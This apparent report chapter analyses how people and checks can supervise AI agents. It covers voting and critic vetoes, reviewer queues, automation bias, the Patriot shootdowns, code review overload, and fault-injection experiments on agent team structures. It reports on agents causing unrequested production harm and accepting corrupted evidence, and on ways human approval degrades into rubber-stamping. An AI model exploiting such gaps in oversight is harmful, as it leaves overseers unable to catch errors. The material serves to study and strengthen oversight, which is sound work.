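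Agents' errors can also be correlated. Patel and colleagues model this with a formula in which all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. With their figure of 0.08 for ρ and a 5% error rate, thirteen votes leave up to about 4,000 defects per million (0.08 × 5% = 0.4%), and more votes can't reduce this. They state that the design tolerates a correlation as high as 0.99, but solving their equation for 3.4 defects per million gives a limit below 0.0001.

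A fall from 50,000 defects per million to about 4,000 would still be a large improvement. But the same formula gives about 5,100 with only five votes, so the other eight votes add little.

The experiments include one observation that can test the independence assumption. Patel and colleagues report that agents disagreed enough to trigger extra runs on about 11% of actions. If each agent erred independently 5% of the time, a 3–2 split would occur on only about 2% of actions. Either the agents erred more often than the calculation assumes, or the software treated equivalent answers as different.

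A vote also can't settle what counts as correct. In one example, agents disagreed over whether a security problem was "critical" or only "high", and nine votes went 6–3 for "critical". The paper treats the majority as right, but the split was more useful because it prompted a person to look at the case. The retailer could use votes the same way, paying refunds when the agents agree and sending the other cases to the team leader.

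### The team of rivals

A second design gives agents different jobs and lets some of them block others' work. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system built by their company, Isotopes AI. A planner sets the criteria for success before the work begins, and the user approves the plan. Writer agents then produce code, charts and reports. Critic agents, which run on models from other suppliers, check the results against the criteria. Any critic can veto the work and send it back for another attempt. If attempts keep failing, the system turns to the user.

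Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 sessions with customers.

| Stage | Sessions that reached it | Sessions it resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 | 25% |
| Code and chart critics | 392 | 344 | 88% |
| Final critic of the whole output | 48 | 7 | 15% |

Users rejected the work in the remaining 41 sessions. The company reports this as a success rate of 92.1%.

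The code critic resolved 337 sessions and the chart critic seven, with no overlap. The lack of overlap reflects how the company divided the work, since one critic reads code and the other looks at charts. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues take it as evidence that the two have independent weaknesses, but the company would have to give both critics the same output to measure correlation. The paper does acknowledge that independence between the layers is an approximation.

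The final critic may have scored low because it is a poor critic, or because the errors left at that stage are ones that every model tends to miss. The data can't separate these explanations. The final critic helped in only seven of 522 sessions, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues estimate that another equally effective layer would save six more.

The study counts a session as a success if the critics approved the work and the user didn't reject it, so the success rate includes sessions with wrong figures that nobody noticed. The company also couldn't tell how many of the 392 sessions sent back for more work had been right the first time. The study therefore measures neither of the two error rates in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

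Repeated attempts also weaken the veto. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that a wrongful veto does little harm because later attempts move towards approval, but unsound work gets those later attempts too. If a critic accepts 20% of unsound work and judges each attempt afresh, it will accept 79% of unsound pieces within seven attempts, even if the writer fixes nothing. The writer presumably fixes a good deal, but approval on the seventh attempt is still weaker evidence of sound work than approval on the first. 109 sessions needed six or more extra attempts.

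A smaller test used a task with a known answer, a $40 discrepancy between invoices and recorded expenses. The team found it in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent in 6 of 10. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the team's favour would occur by chance about one time in 13. The team also differed from the single agent in ways other than having critics, so the test doesn't isolate the critics' contribution. In five further trials, the researchers asked the single agent to check an answer it had got right, and it switched to a wrong one in three. The sample is tiny, but it doesn't support letting an agent review itself.

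The 41 rejected sessions are the best evidence here on whether adding people helps. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the rejections to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that needed outside knowledge. The users caught what critics from several suppliers had missed because they knew what they had wanted. A team leader who sees only the agent's file lacks that knowledge, and will also be tired after reviewing hundreds of files in a day.

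### When another layer is worth adding

Extra attempts used 38.6% of the computing credits and 21.8% of the working time in the 392 sessions that needed them. For a financial report, that is probably worthwhile for the first critics, which resolved 344 sessions, but it isn't worthwhile for every further layer or every task.

Another required approval improves reliability when a wrongful acceptance is expensive, unsound proposals are still reaching the last reviewer, and the new reviewer can detect problems that the others can't. Organisations most easily neglect the last condition. A second reviewer who phones the customer meets it best, followed by a different model reading the same file, and then a second run of the same model. If the receipt in the file is forged, all the models may accept it.

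Sometimes the error comes from unclear instructions. If a retailer's instructions are unclear about whether a "goodwill gesture" may exceed the price of the product, five reviewers can agree on the wrong interpretation. Another approval would then only delay the refund, and the retailer should rewrite the instructions.

An approval layer that no longer helps is hard to spot, because a second reviewer who never refuses anything may have stopped reading or may be checking the work of an excellent first reviewer. Organisations can distinguish the two cases by planting errors for the second reviewer to find.

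## How many agents a person can supervise

A reviewer who approves everything may have too much to read. Suppose the retailer's team leader supervises twenty refund agents, and each one asks for approval six times an hour. If the leader spends 30 seconds on each request, reviewing all 120 takes the full hour.

The trouble starts well before the twentieth agent, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. When three arrive together, two have to wait, and the leader can't use a quiet minute to get ahead on requests that nobody has made yet. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), then

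average wait = review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the hour that reviews fill.

| Agents | Share of the hour filled (ρ) | Average wait before the leader looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows all day |

Going from 18 agents to 19 adds about 6% to the leader's work and more than doubles the wait.

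The table assumes that agents start on the next claim while they wait. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue is limited because waiting agents send no new requests. Twenty agents would then each wait about a minute and a half per request and complete roughly 13% less work than they could without the wait. With forty agents, about half would be idle at any moment, so the extra twenty would add almost no output.

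In practice, a leader can usually supervise fewer agents than the formula predicts. If a faulty batch of kettles triples the requests, even ten agents produce 180 an hour, 60 more than the leader can handle, and the backlog keeps growing. The leader also needs time to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes ten seconds per request, fifteen agents fill the leader's hour instead of twenty.

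### What overloaded supervisors do

A leader with a backlog of requests has three easy ways to clear it. She can approve requests without reading them, which at five seconds each lets her clear 720 an hour but gives the agents the real authority. She can approve them in batches, such as ten refunds on one screen, which saves switching time but makes one bad refund among nine good ones easy to miss. Or she can raise the limit on what agents can approve themselves, say from $100 to $200, but the higher limit stays in force on quiet days, when she would have had time to read the requests.

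Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently do push back on some questions, though someone may reject a plan as a matter of taste. This is better evidence of whether people are still reading than the 97% approval rate for commands, which could be that high even if people read every command, because most commands are harmless.

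To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they may have been careless because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing the prompts with an automated check.

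Experience changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. According to a summary by Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The figures can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

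### Span of control and fan-out

Long before AI agents existed, management writers asked how many people one manager can oversee. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted the relationships that might need a manager's attention, including those among subordinates and those between the manager and every possible group of them. His formula for n subordinates, n(2^(n−1) + n − 1), gives 100 relationships for five people and 222 for six. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick held that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks.

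Graicunas's formula overcounts, since most of those groups never form, but Urwick's condition about interlocking work is important. Span of control, the number of subordinates one supervisor oversees, varies widely with the type of work. Joan Woodward surveyed about 100 firms in Essex in the 1950s and found that first-line supervisors typically had nearly 50 workers in mass production and about 15 in continuous processes such as refining.

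Robotics researchers turned the question into something they could measure. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore it before its performance becomes unacceptable. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, is then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

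An agent that works alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 20, and 20 such agents would fill the leader's whole hour. Fan-out is therefore a ceiling, and a manager who assigns that many agents to one person will get the results in the last row of the table. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, calculated that ten robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warned that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs that operators are more effective below their maximum capacity.

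Measured values vary as much as Woodward's. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots diminished after about eight, and that Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. But in a simulated rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was only 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that couldn't.

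A leader at the retailer can supervise more agents if the agents work longer between requests, if each request is quick to understand, or if one answer settles many claims ("refund every kettle from this batch"). The leader can supervise fewer if requests come in bursts or a late answer does damage. The same is true if the agents' work is interdependent, because the leader then has to check combinations. For example, twenty refund agents are easier to supervise than ten refund agents and ten pricing agents whose decisions affect each other.

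Controlled evidence on people supervising several AI agents is still limited. *ParallelPilot* (2026) compared an interface for monitoring parallel coding agents with a simpler baseline. Participants using the new interface ran an average of 3.25 agents at once, about one more than with the baseline, and completed more work. Their ratings of their control over the agents and their confidence in steering them didn't change significantly. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* also keeps three or four sessions open. These people were setting the agents' tasks as well as checking them, and most of the study's participants had little practice with parallel agents, so three or four isn't necessarily the limit for a refund department. Running that many agents also doesn't mean they would have caught every agent's errors.

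### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

In the queue model, every review gets 30 seconds of full attention, but people who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to stop checking it. This over-reliance, called automation bias, leads them to miss the machine's errors or accept its recommendations without thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a second bias, anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval screen that opens with "Refund $400?" encourages anchoring. The retailer could hide the agent's amount on some claims until the leader has entered hers.

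People can also work hard at checking and still miss errors. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected coding agents' output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A manager therefore can't tell from a supervisor's activity or confidence whether the supervision is working.

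The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator has to monitor the machine, which people do badly when little happens, and take over when something unusual goes wrong, with little recent practice. Bainbridge added that the first generation of operators relies on skills learned before automation, which the next generation may never acquire. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

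In the refund department, a leader who spent years as a clerk can often sense that a claim is odd. Her successor may have seen only claims that an agent had already written up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than their reviewers can check, and lists loss of skill as one effect. The paper also notes that saturation can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it.

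### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which shoot down incoming missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The system's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to shoot, and they fired.

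The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The aircraft's identification equipment didn't answer, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display.
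- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.
- The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators also concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Following the rules did not prevent the shootdown because the rules had the same flaw as the software.

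In April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. Having more people in the chain didn't help because they all made the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. But it found that the largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 US engagements, or 18%, although two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of only about 0.005%. When real threats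 are this rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing. The counts exclude false alarms that crews rejected, so they can't be used to measure how often the human check worked.

Hawley traces the operators' automation bias to decisions that others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but operator training, which consisted largely of rote drills, never covered this. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also admitted that some of the skills controllers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" over 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Bainbridge had predicted a very similar loss of skill.

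The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. More control alone would have achieved little. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already decide whether to fire, but it had a minute to question what the screen showed and lacked the information to do so.

### Twice the code from each developer

The best current record of what happens when output outgrows the reviewers comes from code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

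By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, though its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools.

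Total changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of changes that received a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, while the number that received none roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but gave about twice as many silent approvals. Some silent approvals surely followed a careful read.

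The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They claim no more than that, because the reversal rate excludes undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The review figures are trends without a comparison group. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and its experience may not be typical.

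*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public code from 224 organisations, about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI had a human reviewer other than their author. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. AI review hasn't clearly relieved human reviewers either. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said it improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty in keeping up.

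### Every action, a sample or the exceptions

Suppose 200 of the retailer's 10,000 daily claims are wrong, and the retailer has eight hours of human review a day. If reviewers look at every claim, they have under three seconds for each and might catch 10% of the errors. If they spend a minute on each claim, they can read 480 and catch perhaps 70% of the errors in those. They could pick the 480 at random or let the system flag them. The table assumes that the flagged claims contain 60% of the errors.

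| Method | Errors caught per day | Errors that escape | What the supervisor must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 20 | Anything that looks normal at a glance | The exact action, what it affects and whether anyone can reverse it |
| Review a random sample | 7 | Nearly all individual errors, especially rare ones | The original evidence, and the error rate over time |
| Review exceptions | 84 | Errors that raise no flag, such as confident mistakes | The reason for the flag, the missing evidence and the number of unflagged cases |

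Reviewing exceptions catches by far the most errors, as long as the filter flags the right claims. If the flagged claims contained only 5% of the errors, reviewing them would be no better than reviewing a random sample. The supervisor can't detect this from the flagged claims alone, because a filter that misses a new kind of fraud just flags fewer claims.

A sample catches few errors, but it shows when the error rate changes. If errors rose from 2% to 6% of claims, reviewers would find about 20 a day instead of seven. The retailer could also move 80 of its 480 reviews to randomly chosen unflagged claims. It would catch about 14 fewer errors a day and find about 14 a month that the filter had missed, but those 14 would be its only evidence of what kinds of errors the filter misses.

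Neither reviewing a sample of actions nor relying on the agent to flag its doubts will reliably prevent a rare disaster. A sample of 480 actions has less than a 5% chance of including the one in 10,000 that would delete the customer records, and the agent may be confident about that action. For such actions the retailer needs a fixed rule that stops every action of that type, however confident the agent is.

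### Is routine approval worth keeping?

The same test with planted commands provides the strongest evidence against routine approval. Anthropic's automated check, which screens for destructive or irreversible actions and actions outside the user's own environment, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked 143, and the check had missed only six of those. Adding human review to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

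The value of those six depends on the stakes. If the average loss is $100 per action, as with the $10 million database considered earlier, a reviewer who works alone and catches 13.6% of errors saves $13.60 per review, well above the $4 that the review costs. When the automated check runs first, the same reviewer saves only 57 cents per review.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

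Requiring approval slows an agent down even when nobody reads the requests carefully, and the delay alone can be enough to prevent harm. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and it might have saved PocketOS's database. A timed hold on irreversible actions provides that delay without requiring 120 clicks an hour, though somebody still has to be able to notice the problem and cancel the action during the hold.

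Approval may also have a deterrent effect, since an engineer who knows that a colleague will see each request may give an agent narrower access. Agents have no careers to protect, so any deterrence would have to work mostly through the people who set them up. None of the experiments measured this effect, and it would weaken once those people realised that the colleague approves everything.

The people with low catch rates also had to answer prompt after prompt. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the retailer's team leader gets two such requests a week instead of 120 an hour, she can spend twenty minutes on each and phone someone before she decides.

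## Which reporting structures withstand faults

Even a team leader who reviews only two high-stakes requests a week has to be available when they arrive. If she is ill, the reporting structure determines whether the requests go to somebody else or wait in her queue.

Suppose one of the retailer's departments has seven members: a head, two team leaders, and two agents under each leader. The retailer could connect them in four ways:

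- **Sequence:** each member passes the work to the next, as on an assembly line.
- **Tree:** the head deals with the two leaders, and each leader deals with two agents. This is the usual formal hierarchy.
- **Flat group:** everybody can contact everybody.
- **Tree with cross-links:** the tree stays, but each agent can also contact one agent in the other team.

| Structure | Links | If one member drops out | If one message gets lost |
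|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 6 | Losing the middle member splits the rest into two groups of three | Nobody further along receives it |
| Tree | 6 | Losing the head separates the teams, and losing a leader cuts off two agents | The whole branch below misses it |
| Flat group | 21 | The other six stay connected | Any colleague who has the information can supply it |
| Tree with two cross-links | 8 | The other six stay connected | An agent can ask its counterpart in the other team |

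Adding two links to the tree protects it against the loss of any one member as well as adding fifteen would. The flat group is safer if two members drop out together, because a cross-linked agent that loses both its leader and its counterpart is cut off.

A path is useful only if members use it, and the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments often didn't ask. The table also assumes that a failed member goes silent. If it sends wrong figures instead, those figures can directly reach six colleagues in the flat group but only one in the sequence. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments on structure comes from the difference between these two kinds of failure.

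### Adding links to a hierarchy

Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003), in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, worked out where extra links help a hierarchy most. Their model starts with a tree in which every superior has the same number of subordinates, then adds links one at a time. These links carry information but no authority, like informal contacts between colleagues.

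Chance decides which two members get the next link, but some pairs are likelier than others. One influence is D, the depth of the lowest superior the two members share, counted down from the top. The other is their organisational distance,

x = √(d₁² + d₂² − 2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of levels between each member and that shared superior. Two agents under the same leader have a distance of 0, and two agents in different teams under the same head have a distance of √6, or about 2.4. The probability of a link is proportional to

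e^(−D/λ) × e^(−x/ζ)

A small λ concentrates the links near the top of the organisation, and a small ζ concentrates them among close colleagues. If both are 0.5 in the seven-member department, the two team leaders are about seven times as likely to get the first link as two agents in the same team, and about 130 times as likely as two agents in different teams.

Dodds and colleagues tested the resulting networks for two kinds of robustness. Congestion robustness is the ability to keep any one member from being overloaded. In the model, members pass each message to whichever contact is closest to the recipient, or up to their superior if no contact leads there. The researchers recorded the share of all messages that the busiest member handles. If the department exchanges 1,000 messages an hour and the head handles 30% of them, the head needs capacity for 300 an hour.

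Connectivity robustness is an organisation's ability to stay connected when members drop out. The model removes some members and measures what share of the rest still belongs to the largest connected group. Most of the simulations used a tree of about 3,900 members in six ranks, with five subordinates to each superior. Without extra links, removing the person at the top would leave five separate groups, each with 20% of the remaining members. Removing the next rank as well would leave 25 groups with 4% each.

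| Network | Where the extra links go | Congestion | Lost members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | Poor | Very good |
| Local team | Between members with the same immediate superior | Poor | Poor |
| Random interdivisional | Between the largest divisions | Poor | Very good |
| Core-periphery | Among the top person's direct subordinates | Good, but small changes can ruin it | Poor |
| Multiscale | At every rank, most densely near the top | Good | Nearly as good as random |

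Multiscale networks cope well with both congestion and the loss of members because they have links at different ranks. A message between distant members has to travel up to a superior they share, so load builds up at the top, and links between senior members relieve it. If those senior members are removed, only links lower down hold the rest of the network together. When Dodds and colleagues removed whole ranks from the top down, the multiscale network began to fragment only after it had lost four of its six ranks.

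About one extra link per member achieved most of the reduction in congestion, while random links and links within teams needed roughly ten times as many. Adding one link per member uses very few of the 7.6 million possible pairs, but it doubles the number of links in the tree. The benefit grows with size. At one fixed processing limit per member, a random network could grow to about 1,600 members before anyone became overloaded, a core-periphery network to about 5,500 and a multiscale network to about 9,300.

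If a department's teams rarely need each other, so that messages stay within teams, all the networks cope with congestion equally well and the plain tree needs the fewest links.

The model gives every member the same capacity, which doesn't fit a hybrid organisation. The retailer's people sit mostly in the upper ranks and can answer perhaps 120 requests an hour, while the agents below them can exchange thousands of messages. Links between agents might therefore relieve the people even more than in the model. With a link between them, the pricing agent could also have warned the refund agent about the half-price kettles, without either having authority over the other. However, such links mean that the team leaders see less of what the agents tell each other.

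### A second path for the evidence

In this model, messages always arrive and are always correct. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted messages between AI agents working in teams on 100 tasks, such as shopping online, managing a shop's website and repairing software. They made more than 29,000 runs and analysed 15,882 faults that reached their target.

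The agents worked in three arrangements:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Flat:** the same sequence, plus a direct path that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs a worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

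When faults occurred, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%. In flat teams, the evidence also reached the deciding agent by a second path. When the message from the worker to the verifier was lost, the deciding agent still had its own copy, and the success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than in sequential teams. When the fault came earlier, in the request to the worker or in the results from its tools, the second path had no useful evidence to carry, and the advantage was less than one percentage point.

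The overall gap is so large partly because of where the researchers put the faults. In the main test, five of the six kinds of fault affected evidence on its way from the worker, where the flat teams had an extra path. A company that mostly loses requests would gain almost nothing from the same design.

The names of the arrangements are also misleading, because the "flat" team is a sequence with one cross-link and the "hierarchical" team is one supervisor with one subordinate. A supervisor who got evidence from two workers, or could look at the source, would also have a second path, so the result is not evidence against ranks. Shen and colleagues found that the organisation chart made little difference in 90 agent consultancies, but they did not deliberately disrupt messages, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

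Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the structure with changing the model, using 1,408 faulted cases matched across all the teams and models. Switching to the flat arrangement recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures. Switching between DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models recovered between 0.2% and 4.5%, and these were mostly different failures. Changing the model probably helped less because a model cannot use evidence it does not receive, though a stronger model might be better at noticing that a message is incomplete.

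### Failures that nobody notices

Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on what had happened to the message.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence was missing | 76.2% |
| The evidence was wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived again | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker got lost | 2.3% |
| The evidence got lost or missed its deadline | 0% |

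An incomplete message looks normal, so it is harder to notice than a missing one, which usually stops the work. In one task on a discussion forum, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The run counted as a failure because of the missing evidence, even though the final answer was correct. The failure rates therefore probably overstate how often a customer would get a wrong answer, though an auditor would also care about incomplete evidence.

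The second path barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential ones. Because the flat teams had far fewer failures of other kinds, silent ones made up 51.6% of their failures, against 18.6% in the sequential teams. Counting only visible failures would therefore exaggerate how much the flat structure improved reliability.

A second path can hide a broken check. In a smaller test, the flat teams completed every faulted task, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent along the way had accepted bad evidence. If the retailer looked only at final refunds, it would think its verifier worked until the direct path failed too.

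Extra copies of the same evidence don't protect against a fault that all the copies share, much as reviewers with correlated errors miss the same bad refunds. When the researchers corrupted the evidence on every path, the flat teams failed in all 18 runs. For example, if a scanner misreads a receipt and the result goes to both the refund agent and the team leader, they both get the same wrong number.

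Going back to the source works better. In the website tasks, agents often looked up the same table several times. After a lost tool result, 82 of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with one model received a table from a later lookup, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues added two kinds of protection to teams that had failed 106 times. Resending lost requests and removing duplicates fixed 67.9% of the failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing fixed the other 32.1%. Each method fixed only failures that the other could not, so the retailer would need both. Fetching evidence again adds fairly little work, because it happens only when a check fails.

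None of these teams included people. A human team leader might notice three empty fields on a refund form, but might miss them with 119 other requests waiting.

### An earlier test that favoured hierarchy

In an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that hierarchical teams withstood faults best. They put one faulty agent into each of six existing agent teams and had the teams write programs, solve trick arithmetic problems, translate sentences and judge which of two texts was better.

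To create some faults, the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions so that it still did its job but introduced subtle errors. To create others, they left the agent unchanged and altered its messages, by default a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. They did not tell the other agents about the faults.

| Structure | Teams | Average loss on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
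| Flat | Camel, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

These losses are points on the scale, although Huang and colleagues present them as percentages. They are averages over both kinds of fault and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The hierarchical structure also lost the fewest points with a Llama model, though its loss rose to 20.5 points when the researchers altered the messages.

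At first sight this contradicts the newer study, but the two tested different things under the same names.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | One message between healthy agents | One agent that keeps making errors |
| "Flat" | A sequence with an extra path to the deciding agent | Agents that all talk to each other, only two of them in Camel |
| "Hierarchical" | One supervisor and one worker | In MAD, a judge who hears two debaters |
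| Loses least | Flat | Hierarchical |

Huang and colleagues attribute their result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and so has a better chance of spotting the bad one. In the newer study, the deciding agent in the winning "flat" teams similarly received the evidence by two routes. On this reading, both results suggest that whoever decides should not depend on a single source, and the reporting structure matters mainly because it determines how many sources there are.

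Each structure is represented by only two teams, which also differ in their instructions, tools and size. A more controlled comparison gave four agents arithmetic problems. In one version, a leader coordinated three workers (a star), and in the other, all four agents could talk to each other.

| | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Everyone connected | 28% | 20% | 16% |

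The star did better throughout, but it also started with a higher score. If the test used the study's full set of 50 problems, the faults made the star miss three or four more problems and the connected group four or six more, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

The hierarchy's good result also depends on which agent is faulty. In the main test, the faulty agent was a worker or a debater, never the one in charge. Huang and colleagues also made a second agent in AgentVerse faulty on the arithmetic task. With rewritten instructions, accuracy was 16% when only the problem solver was faulty, 14% when the problem solver and critic were faulty, and 2% when the problem solver and planner were faulty. An orchestrator that misreads the refund policy will likewise do more damage than a refund agent that misreads it, because every agent below follows the orchestrator's plan.

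Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite these figures in their paper on critics with a veto, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a veto. Checks also helped teams without a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues told a sequence of programming agents to challenge one another and added an inspector that corrected messages. With a faulty agent, the sequence's score rose from 43 to 75, close to the 76 it had scored without a fault. A retailer that already has a working sequence may find it easier to add checks than to reorganise it.

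### How errors grow with the team

A price list becomes less reliable with every agent that writes part of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measured how much errors grew under different structures. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), they grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 among agents with a central coordinator.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the difference to checking. An orchestrator compares its workers' reasoning before combining their results, and peers who debate check each other's reasoning in much the same way, whereas independent agents have no such step.

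A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* shows how this could work. As in the 50-step refund, errors are independent and any uncaught error spoils the result. If twenty agents each err 1% of the time, the chance of failure is about 18%. If a coordinator catches 74% of the errors, the chance falls to about 5%. The ratio between these two chances is roughly the ratio between the two measured factors.

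The ranking of the factors is more convincing than their sizes. In this model the factor can't exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. In a smaller team, something else must be adding to the errors. The scaling study also reports an increase of only 4.6% for independent agents, evidently on a different measure.

A coordinator that doesn't check the work it passes on can make faults worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked errors as they spread through agent teams and found that they reached the whole team faster when a hub relayed the messages than when the team was decentralised. A coordinator's position lets it compare everybody's work, but also send a mistake to everybody. The retailer therefore has reason to test the orchestrator's checks with planted errors before giving it more agents.

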